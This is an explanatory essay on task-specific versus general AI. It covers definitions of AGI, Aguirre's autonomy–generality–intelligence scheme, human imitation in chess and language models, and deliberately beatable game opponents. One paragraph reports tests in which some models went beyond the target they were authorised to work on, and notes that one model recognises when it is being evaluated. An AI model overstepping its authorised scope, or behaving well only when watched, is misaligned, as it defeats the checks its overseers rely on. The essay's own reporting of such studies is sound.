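# Task-Specific AI or Human-Level AI: How the Choice Is Made and What Speaks for Each

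## What "narrow", "general", "tool" and "human-level" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things for which people use their intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Its founders in the 1950s hoped to build machines with the whole range of human abilities. Most of what their successors put into use was more limited, such as programs that play chess, filters that catch junk mail and software that turns speech into text. The largest AI companies have since returned to the wider aim and now sell systems that write, program, analyse documents and operate other software.

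Their return to that aim raises two questions, which people often confuse. The design question, for whoever builds or buys a system, is whether it should serve a stated task by any method that works or reproduce the way people solve problems. The policy question, for society, is whether developers should refrain from building machines that match people across the full range of tasks, and build powerful but limited systems instead.

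Whether a system copies human methods and how wide a range of tasks it can handle are separate questions. The expert systems of the 1980s copied human methods, since programmers wrote down the rules that specialists followed, but each worked in a single field. Developers trained language models to predict text, without modelling how the brain works, and got systems that are useful for many different tasks. A designer can therefore reject imitation of people and still build a general system, and a lawmaker who wants to prevent human-level machines gains little from a rule about method.

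### Narrow and general systems

A narrow, or task-specific, system is built and tested for one task or a small family of tasks and is of little use for anything else. A common example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The builder of a narrow system normally starts from a specification, which states what the system must do, for whom, under what conditions and how success is measured. A general-purpose system can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI language model behind one version of ChatGPT, could draft a contract, explain a theorem and write a computer program. Generality is the breadth of that range, counting the tasks a system can quickly learn as well as those it can already do.

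*Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) makes the same distinction in terms of predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no person could foresee, but its scope is predictable because it will only play chess. The scope of a general system is uncertain too. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model gained abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. The two kinds of system can also differ enormously in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

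Many systems are neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. A company can turn a general model into a product for one job, such as sorting insurance claims, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data chosen for that purpose. Customers then see a narrow product, but the model inside it may still be able to do many other things.

### Tools and agents

Narrowness concerns what a system can do, while "tool" and "agent" are the usual words for whether it acts on the world. A tool works out and displays an answer or a plan and leaves the action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out actions over several steps to reach a goal. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step.

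A self-driving car is narrow because it can only drive, but it is also an agent because it brakes and steers without anyone approving each movement. A chatbot without access to other software is general, since it can discuss almost any subject, but it is a tool, since it only produces text and nothing happens until somebody acts on it. AlphaFold is both narrow and a tool. A general system that can book a flight as well as suggest one is an agent.

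How general a system is depends largely on the trained model, but whether it is a tool or an agent depends much more on what people connect the model to. If a developer gives a chatbot a web browser, a password and permission to click, the same model becomes an agent. Engineers call the software around the model a harness or scaffold. Anyone who promises that a system is "only a tool" is therefore making a promise about its connections and permissions, which a later customer may change.

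Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely, to include agents of limited scope if people have guaranteed control over them. Some of his tools would therefore count as agents under the definitions given here. He also warns that a tool is not necessarily safe, giving the chainsaw as an example.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and his essay is a work of advocacy. Its central scheme is useful even to readers who reject the conclusion. He rates systems on three properties. Autonomy is independence of action. Generality is breadth of scope and adaptability. Intelligence, in his special sense, is competence at cognitive tasks, and he calls it strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. His appendix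 lists examples and counter-examples for each property:

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes | No | Not rated |
| AlphaFold | Not rated | No | Yes |
| MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program | Not rated | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No |

The entry for GPT-4 may surprise readers, because the model did as well as typical people on law and university entrance examinations, but Aguirre sets the bar higher, at expert performance.

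He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems in which all three properties are strong. Until now, he says, only humans have combined them, and the combination makes people much more effective than software. A machine with all three could replace people altogether, whereas earlier machines replaced them only in particular jobs, and it could also escape human control. He thinks people can manage a system that lacks one of the three. A driverless car cannot do financial work, an expert system that only answers questions needs somebody to carry out its advice, and a general assistant of modest ability can do only modest harm. He therefore proposes caps on computing power and stricter liability for systems that combine all three properties.

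He points out two of the difficulties himself. Pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, so a very capable and general system may be hard to keep passive. He also concedes that an expert system for virology probably deserves closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and takes no action, which in effect means that a dangerous subject can matter as much as a dangerous combination of properties. The ratings are also somewhat loose. MuZero counts as general because one learning method mastered chess, Go and dozens of video games, but each trained copy plays only one game and is therefore narrow by the definition given above.

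The scheme dates from March 2025, when Aguirre could still describe the leading general systems as mostly tool-like because they helped a user and seldom acted alone. He noted that the companies were already turning to agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities that followed a meeting of scientists in Singapore, describe a sharp rise during 2025 in both the number of agents in use and their autonomy. They write that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

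The table's entry for GPT-4 is a poor guide to its successors, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers need not build a special connection for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software among its uses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of work with ordinary computer programs, the company reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra fits Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy, which covers systems that can perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or that someone could easily make do so. It is unclear whether Astra reaches expert level over a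 broad enough range to be strong in all three properties.

A system that can act may also go beyond the target it has authority to work on, a failure that isn't possible for a system confined to answering. OpenAI tested whether its models would do this when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none of the cases. The result deserves some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, and good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

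### What counts as human-level

A human-level system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a general-purpose system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all of them. Both terms describe what a system can do. Its performance setting is the level at which its makers have it perform, which may be lower. For example, a chess program that could beat any grandmaster may be set to play weakly against a beginner.

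The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed it again a few years later as the title of a book. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the term, reports that by then people were calling even spam filters "artificial intelligence", and researchers with the original ambition wanted a separate name. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* says that the meaning of AGI has also slipped since the days when only technical papers used the term.

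Part of the trouble is the phrase "human level". People differ so much in any one kind of mental work, Aguirre objects, that no single level exists, and a machine can be far above people at arithmetic while it is well below them at something else. (Some researchers go further and hold that human intelligence is itself specialised.) Definitions of AGI are attempts to fix a level all the same, and three of them come up often:

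- OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes, has "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in a 2024 paper, replaced the single threshold with a ladder, on which a "competent" AGI does better than half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2025 paper, took as their standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure across ten areas of human cognition.

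For policy, the most important difference between these definitions is how they treat autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires it, Morris and colleagues grade it on a separate scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by cognitive ability. An expert-level system that only answered questions could therefore be AGI under either paper but not under the charter. Someone who proposes "tools, but no AGI" would be forbidding that system under one definition and recommending it under another.

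Definitions of AGI also differ in the level of performance they require. Aguirre uses "weak" AGI for general systems that perform at the level of an average person, and his examples are models that were already on sale when he wrote. He uses "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially all human cognitive work at the level of top experts, which no single person can do. In 2025, a ban on weak AGI would have come too late to prevent it, while a ban on only full AGI would not have affected any existing product.

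The definition of AGI has also mattered financially. Aguirre mentions leaked documents which reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the clause that AGI would have triggered. When a journalist asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether his remark "Welcome to the AGI era" was a formal announcement, he replied that the word no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

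Unsurprisingly, accounts of OpenAI's own position conflict. Franzen writes that the company considers Astra the likely onset of AGI, whereas Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* maintains that OpenAI never made that claim. Huxiu treats the disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, reasoning that a real arrival would end it. That does not follow, because people with incompatible definitions of AGI would keep disagreeing about any machine.

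Stating a definition and then testing a system against it is more productive. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, does this in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, which is about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. His standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. He asked the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had given him the plan. But he stopped before the business began trading, so the trial didn't show whether the model could run it.

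He also asked the model for original research, and it produced a study of how filing fees affect the number of new companies. He rated the work above what he expects of second-year doctoral students. The study ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing, and no person has fully checked the results. When he had the model rebuild a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the fault until he pointed it out. He calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, meaning that it does expert work in many places but has gaps in taste and judgement that are hard to predict. These are one user's trials, without a control group or a blind comparison with human work, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it will do it.

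### Where general systems stood in late 2026

By late 2026 the best general systems could carry out long pieces of professional work on a computer, though their results depended heavily on the surrounding software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own features. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that neither score settles whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economic work. In November Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company says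 the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and statistical analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is impressive, but the model still failed at least once on more than a third of the questions. Whether any of these systems is AGI remains in dispute. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared in September that "AGI has arrived". The specialists in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) did not accept OpenAI's claim of an AGI era, and Mollick, writing about a newer model, would say only "almost".

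## Deciding whether the machine should work the way a person does

Deciding whether a system should solve a problem the way people do is easier once someone has written a specification of the problem. A good specification usually leaves the method open.

Suppose a delivery company wants software to plan routes for its vans. Its specification might require the quickest legal route from the depot to any address in the city, within two seconds, for drivers who will follow it on a phone. The company could measure success by timing a few hundred real trips against the routes its experienced drivers would have chosen. A driver who plans in her head starts from the main roads she knows and allows for the roadworks she passed yesterday. The classic computer method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, instead keeps a list of junctions with the shortest travel time found so far to each. It repeatedly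 takes the junction with the lowest time not yet final, makes that time final, and checks whether going through that junction gives a quicker way to its neighbours. When the destination's time is final, the program has found the quickest route on that map. Nobody could do this mentally for a whole city, but the program doesn't have to plan as a driver does, because the company needs only good routes delivered on time.

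The requirements must still account for people. If drivers miss turns whenever a route has thirty of them, the quickest route on the map is not the quickest to drive, so the specification should penalize each turn. This changes which route the program must produce but doesn't restrict how it finds that route. A builder has reason to copy people only if the customer needs some human quality in the program's behaviour or method.

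### Four aims for the field

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, sort researchers' aims by two choices. A researcher can study thought or only behaviour, and can judge a machine against people or against an ideal of rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing.

| | Judged against people | Judged against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly: reproduce the steps of human reasoning | Thinking rationally: draw correct conclusions |
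| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly: behave so that nobody can tell the machine from a person | Acting rationally: do what gives the best expected result |

Making a machine think like a person is as much psychology as engineering. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted more than correct solutions from the General Problem Solver, an early program they wrote, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problem. Another approach, thinking rationally, goes back to Aristotle's logic. Its weakness is that logic requires knowledge that is certain, which people seldom have about politics or war.

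Most AI researchers chose to build machines that act rationally. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Russell and Norvig give two reasons for preferring this aim. First, rational action covers more than correct reasoning, since pulling a hand off a hot stove is rational but involves no inference. Second, rationality is mathematically definite, so an engineer can sometimes derive a design that provably achieves it. Nobody can derive a design from "behave like a person", because we can learn how people behave only by observing them. In practice, computing the best action usually takes too long, so engineers settle for an approximation.

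The textbook also describes a drawback of this choice, which is that somebody has to supply the objective. The rules of chess include one, but a self-driving car with the sole aim of avoiding injury would never leave the garage. A workable objective has to weigh progress against risk, and perhaps against annoying other drivers. A person fills in much of what the instructions leave out, but a program that optimises a stated goal does not, so a builder who gives up the human method has to specify the objective more carefully.

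### What imitation costs

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game that is the best-known way of judging a machine against people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version later known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

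In one of the sample questions in Turing's paper, the player has to add 34957 and 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but he explains later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The builder therefore has to do extra work to make a fast, accurate machine slower and less accurate, and both changes would be faults in a machine used for accounting.

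In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford argued that the field should drop the Turing test as a goal. They objected partly to its experimental design. A machine passes when the judge finds no difference between it and a person, which may mean that the machine is intelligent or only that the judge asked poor questions. The test also gives no credit for partial progress, because a player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose.

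The judges also change. At the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test, judges quickly recognised many programs because their replies partly resembled those of Eliza, an early conversation program. Some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-made paragraphs. One winning program sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced to correct it at human speed. Hayes and Ford wrote that researchers would have to build "an artificial con artist" to succeed.

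Hayes and Ford's practical objection matters more to a buyer. They point out that the world has plenty of people and that many programs are useful because they are unlike us. Critics had called expert systems brittle because they worked only in their intended field. Hayes and Ford reply that nobody holds this against other machines, and they look forward to owning "useful idiot savants" for mowing the lawn and preparing taxes. This reply defends narrow machines rather than machines that work differently from people, since expert systems copied human methods.

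They compare the test with the history of flight. For centuries inventors tried to make mechanical birds, with flapping wings and sometimes a beak, and even Otto Lilienthal's gliders had wings and tails modelled on bird anatomy. Progress came quickly once engineers set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated lift, power-to-weight ratio and the several kinds of stability as separate problems and solved them one at a time, with devices that no bird has. Engineers discovered the principle of the airfoil by experimenting with artificial flyers, and people could recognise it in a gull's wing only after that. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound, though none can land on a branch.

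The comparison is persuasive for tasks like route-finding, where success can be measured without reference to people, but weaker for conversation or teaching, where success is measured largely by how people react. Hayes and Ford also make a concession that later became important. They write that while inventors knew almost nothing about flight, copying as much of the bird as possible made good sense, if only to find out which parts were essential.

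### What can be said for the test

Turing foresaw the objection that a machine might fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called the objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. On this reading, passing is good evidence of intelligence, but failing proves little. This is a fair defence of the test as evidence, but it does not answer the case against making the test a research goal, since a builder who wants a machine to pass must still make it imitate human mistakes.

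Another reply is that most of the work needed to pass the Turing test would be useful anyway, and only the effort spent disguising the machine as a person would be wasted. To withstand a good interrogator, a machine must be able to use language, store knowledge, reason and learn, and Russell and Norvig observe that the same abilities help a machine act rationally.

In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) responds to the view that the Turing test is too easy to cheat by arguing that a rigorous judge has more power than people suppose. The judge can ask what he calls subcognitive questions, such as how well an invented word would suit a breakfast cereal, which draw on associations that a person builds up over a lifetime. French argues that such questions can reveal even physical differences between the players, and that no computer could pass unless it had experienced the world as people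 do. Language models cast some doubt on that conclusion, because they learn from the writing of billions of people without having lived a human life. But if French is right about how sensitive the test is, that is a reason not to use it as a specification, since few customers need a machine whose answers show that it has had a human body.

### Chess as a trial of the methods

Chess has a fixed objective, and anyone can measure a program's strength by playing it against others. Over seventy years, programmers copied the way people play to very different degrees, so chess allows a fairer comparison of these approaches than conversation does.

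The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the main options early, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The first step was to score a position with a formula, which he based on the maxims of human players. The formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It deducts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's.

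Under what Shannon called the type A strategy, a chess program lists every legal move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, and scores the positions at the end. It then works backwards to its best move, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give about a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. Even at a million positions per second, which Shannon thought very optimistic, each move would take more than 16 minutes.

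Chess masters were clearly selective about the moves they examined. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked them to think aloud over a position, and in one experiment the master considered 44 positions in all. Shannon's type B strategy borrows this selectiveness. The program follows checks, captures and threats further than quiet moves, ignores moves that look pointless, and applies its formula for evaluating a position only when no exchange of pieces is under way. Shannon did not want to copy masters any further. He wrote that a computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so its strategy should rely more on calculation than a person's would.

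According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective search remained the most popular approach until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made full search stronger. A program that discards implausible moves will sometimes discard a brilliant one, such as a sacrifice that looks like a blunder. Alpha-beta search is a safer way to save time. It drops a line of play once it has proved that the line cannot affect the final choice, so it examines far fewer positions and still reaches the same answer as a full search. Most later engines were closer to type A (full search), with some selectivity added.

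Mikhail Botvinnik went much further in copying people. A world chess champion and electrical engineer, he spent decades trying to turn a master's thinking into a program called Pioneer. It was meant to choose a target, such as an enemy piece, trace the paths by which other pieces could attack or defend it, and examine only the moves that affected those paths. Pioneer solved some difficult composed positions but never became a competitive player. His team was small and had limited access to computers, so the failure does not prove that the idea was hopeless, but it shows how hard it is for even a champion who is also an engineer to write down what he does. Shannon had anticipated this difficulty, noting that a person can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, while a computer needs an exact description with every exception included.

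IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched far more positions than a person could. Its 30 linked computers, with 16 special chess chips each, examined 200 million positions per second on average. But it also depended heavily on what chess masters knew. Its designers set out to build into the chips every principle for judging a position that they could find in chess books, and added more to cover the known weaknesses of computers.

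DeepMind's AlphaZero then did without that knowledge too. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program only the rules and let it play against itself, beginning with random moves. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. A search then plays out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often, and ends with its own, better-informed set of move probabilities, **π**. After each game the actual result *z* is known (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and the training adjusts the network to reduce

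(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

None of the formula's three terms refers to human play. The first penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the last keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising lines. Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search". During training, AlphaZero also independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

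AlphaZero's four hours of training took a great deal of computation, since 5,000 specialised processors were generating the practice games. The two programs also ran on different hardware, and the fixed minute per move meant that Stockfish could not gain any advantage by saving time for critical positions. These details affect the size of the victory more than its significance. AlphaZero contained the least human chess knowledge, yet it searched more like a master than its rivals did, without having been programmed to do so.

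Go developed slightly differently. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody could find good rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn how. AlphaGo started by learning from recorded human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Human examples therefore helped at first but turned out to be unnecessary.

This history partly contradicts Epstein's *Building a Worthy Opponent*, a paper written when Go programs were still weak. Epstein believed that excelling at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go would require programs with "a cognitive orientation", because masters of Go look at very few moves and rely on visual patterns. Her prediction failed for shogi even before AlphaZero, when programs using highly tuned alpha-beta search defeated human champions. She was right that patterns and selective search would matter in Go. Her forecast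 that machines would have to learn what people could not teach them has also held up very well.

### When being like a person is part of the job

So far the specification has asked only for strong play or a quick route. Some customers want more than that. Epstein lists three reasons for building a human-like player of board games: to compete with people, to teach them and to discuss the game with them. (An enjoyable opponent may need to play below its full strength, as some human-like chess models do.)

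A program that teaches needs to give reasons the pupil can use himself. An engine may choose a move by searching millions of positions, which doesn't help a beginner. Epstein's program, Hoyle, chooses moves by combining many simple principles, such as blocking the opponent's winning move. In a study by Epstein and a colleague, eight students played noughts and crosses and two similar games while thinking aloud. The better players mentioned most of these principles and used them more often than the weaker players did. Hoyle favoured the same principles as the students in the same games, and the games had the same order of difficulty for both. A tutor built this way can give its real reason for a move in words the pupil understands. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had only eight students and very small games. A teaching product could also use a strong engine to find the move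 and a separate program to explain it, provided somebody checks that the explanations are sound.

The requirements are different when the machine has to cooperate with people. In bridge, partners inform each other through their bids. Two copies of a program that had practised only with each other could settle on signals that no human partner would understand, yet their results together would look excellent. If the customer wants a program that can partner people, the specification has to include that requirement, and the builder has to measure how well the program plays with human partners.

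Predictability matters even among strangers. Drivers predict what other cars will do by assuming that a person is driving them. A self-driving car that brakes sharply for a hazard nobody else has noticed may therefore cause a rear-end collision, even if the hazard is real. Engineers can address this by making the car's visible behaviour, such as its timing and signals, easy for people to read. The calculations behind that behaviour don't need to resemble human thought.

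A program that simulates people has to reproduce their errors. A planner who wants to know how fast a crowd can leave a stadium needs simulated people who hesitate, follow one another and go back for a coat. If they all take the best exit at once, the planner will dangerously underestimate the time needed. A psychologist modelling mental arithmetic would want the 30-second pause and the wrong sum, as long as people really do pause and make mistakes in that way. As with Newell and Simon, a program that solves the problems better than people do is a less accurate model of people.

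### What language models change

The history of chess suggests that copying people helps only temporarily, if at all, but the history of language models suggests the opposite. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment), and training adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This formula rewards only the prediction of what people wrote, not truth or usefulness, and training with it produced the first widely useful general systems.

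Hayes and Ford wrote in 1995 that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless. Language models are evidence against this, at least where a program has to communicate with its users. They are not human-like in every respect, but millions of people can use them without training because the models respond to ordinary language much as a person would.

Imitation probably worked for the reason that Hayes and Ford gave for the early bird-copiers. Nobody knew how to write down the rules of good prose or common sense, and nobody had a formula that could score a contract or an explanation, but there were vast numbers of examples. To predict the next line of a proof well, a model has to capture something of what makes the proof work, so it picks up knowledge that no one has to spell out. Botvinnik had tried to describe an expert's method, whereas the developers of language models used experts'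 finished work as the thing to copy and left the training to find some method, human or not, that would reproduce it.

This makes "do not copy people" too broad as advice. When a builder can state the goal but cannot compute a score for it, human examples may be the best available source of skill. Hayes and Ford could accept this without giving up their main argument. They discussed the rivalry in machine translation between programs that represented meaning explicitly and programs that applied statistics to large collections of text. They refused to rule out either, holding that any method that worked or seemed plausible was worth trying.

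There is still a case for starting from the specification, because training a system to imitate people does not ensure that the result is good enough. A model trained only to predict text can be expected to give the wrong total wherever people usually write the wrong total. Developers therefore train models further by using people's ratings of answers and by setting mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. A company that buys a model to process invoices may value its fluent English but can still require it to add correctly and immediately.

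A system can probably move further beyond its human examples when a machine can check its results. Self-play could replace human games in Go because the rules determine the result of every finished game. Few kinds of office work have such a rule, and no rule determines whether a lesson is enjoyable. The model's first version of Mollick's literature course was accurate but joyless, which fits this explanation, although a single trial cannot confirm it.

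## Setting how good the system should be: the opponent that can be beaten

A specification that leaves the method open still has to state how well the system should perform. For most software the obvious answer is "as well as possible", but a computer opponent in a game is the usual exception. It exists to give the player a good game, and it fails at that if it always wins.

Soren Johnson, the lead designer and AI programmer of the strategy game Civilization IV, distinguished "good" AI from "fun" AI in *Playing to Lose*, a 2008 talk to game developers. A good AI plays to win. A player can beat a fun AI if he is skilled or has chosen a low difficulty level, according to *Good AI, but always Fun AI*, a programmer's notes on the talk. When Johnson gave the talk again at Google in 2010, the abstract included the question "Do we even want the AI to win?" He placed Civilization between the two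 extremes, which made its AI hard to write.

### How much strength an opponent has to give up

Chess ratings allow a rough calculation. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results against each other, a player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points higher is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

Suppose a player rated 1500 faces an engine rated 3600. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,100 points gives odds of 10^(2100/400), or about 178,000 to 1, so the player can expect about one point in 178,000 games. At ten games a day, that would take nearly 49 years. For the player to average 0.4 points per game, losing somewhat more often than he wins, the opponent should be only about 70 points stronger, or roughly 1570.

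These ratings are illustrative. Engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so the two numbers are not on quite the same scale, and nobody can check the formula over such a wide gap. An expected score of 0.4 is not a proven ideal either, and some designers aim for 0.5. But no plausible correction changes the main result, that the engine has to play about 2,000 points below its full strength. The reduction also has to be fairly precise, because if the opponent is 100 points stronger than intended, the player's expected score falls from 0.40 to 0.27.

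### Ways of weakening a program

The simplest way to make a program lose more often is to cut its computation, usually by changing one number that limits how many moves ahead it searches. The game programmer Mick West objected that a program weakened this way makes errors no person would make. A shallow search finds every trap within its range, including some that a master might overlook, but it can miss a danger just beyond that range that a beginner would notice, such as a pawn clearly on its way to becoming a queen.

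In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether weakened engines play like weaker people. They drew 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900 on Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating was 1525. They left out the opening moves and moves made in a hurry, then counted how often an engine chose the move the person had played.

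Fifteen versions of Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. The strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every level of human player, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. If a shallow search resembled a weak player, the shallow versions should have predicted weak players best. Limiting the search made the engine weaker without making its moves like a weaker player's. That may not matter to someone who only wants to win now and then, but someone practising for games against people will learn to exploit mistakes that people seldom make.

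A builder can also let the program search at full strength but make it sometimes choose an inferior move from its list of candidates. Stockfish has 21 skill levels that work this way, according to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), and it chooses inferior moves more often at lower levels. The levels are unevenly spaced, with ratings of about 1,468 for level 1, about 2,204 for level 5 and at least 3,200 for level 20, though these values depend on the hardware and the time allowed. If these ratings were on the same scale as his own, the 1500-rated player would expect to score 0.55 against level 1 and less than 0.02 against level 5.

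Deliberate errors can come at the wrong moment and be of the wrong kind, so that an opponent plays brilliantly for ten moves and then gives away a piece. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) quotes a player who liked the paper's more human program because it was not like "Stockfish level 1 making absurd mistakes".

Designers of action games plan the computer's mistakes more carefully. Lars Lidén, who called the technique "artificial stupidity", recommended that a computer-controlled enemy should aim badly and miss with its first shot. The player then knows that someone is shooting at him and has time to take cover, which adds to the excitement. This works until the player notices that the first shot never hits, after which he can ignore it.

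Beginners may not notice even crude mistakes. Tuts+'s *Making AI Fun When Good Enough Is Good Enough*, one developer's account, describes a game in which new players lost badly to a simple, aggressive program and gave up. When several revisions didn't help, the developers made the opponent move at random in the early levels and kept the serious opponent for later ones. They report that some people still lost but far more players stayed, although they give no figures.

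### Hidden handicaps

A designer can also change the rules in the program's favour or against it, without changing how it plays. The Civilization games needed this because their computer players were often too weak, the opposite of the problem in chess. In Game Developer's *GD Column 7* (2009), Johnson explains that the games gave computer players cheaper units, buildings and technologies at the higher difficulty levels, and penalties at the lowest.

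Players rarely objected to these discounts, whose effect in any one turn was too small to notice. They seemed to accept losing the race to build a Wonder, a large project, to a rival with a discount. But they objected when a computer player received free units in a part of the map they could not see, or instantly completed a Wonder on which they had already spent many turns.

Racing games use a similar technique called rubber-banding, in which computer-driven cars speed up when they fall behind the player and slow down when they get ahead. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, a fun race is a close one, and since designers cannot count on players becoming good, they can in effect cheat. Johnson objects that players often notice, and then a win feels less deserved and a defeat looks suspicious. Mario Kart avoids much of this by making the help an open rule. Drivers at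 the back get better items from the boxes on the track, and everyone knows that they will benefit too when they fall behind.

Players sometimes suspect the computer of cheating even when it plays fairly. In Puzzle Quest, new pieces fall onto the board from out of sight and form a match by luck around 2% of the time. Many players were convinced that the computer was arranging these matches for itself, even though the developers insisted that it was not. Johnson advised cheating in the player's favour, by letting lucky matches happen only for the human, and openly giving the computer better equipment to restore the balance. For Civilization IV, he and the other designers deliberately made computer players worse at trading technologies with each other, because in the previous game they had traded as shrewdly as a person would and players took this for a conspiracy.

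Handicaps also affect how clever an opponent seems. Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer, who worked on the shooting game Halo at the studio Bungie, described playtests in which people fought enemies with the same AI but different toughness. The testers thought the tougher enemies were more intelligent, probably because an enemy has to survive for a few seconds before anyone can see it do something clever. These were Bungie's own playtests, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that a designer who weakens an opponent may also make it look less intelligent.

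### Adjusting the difficulty during play

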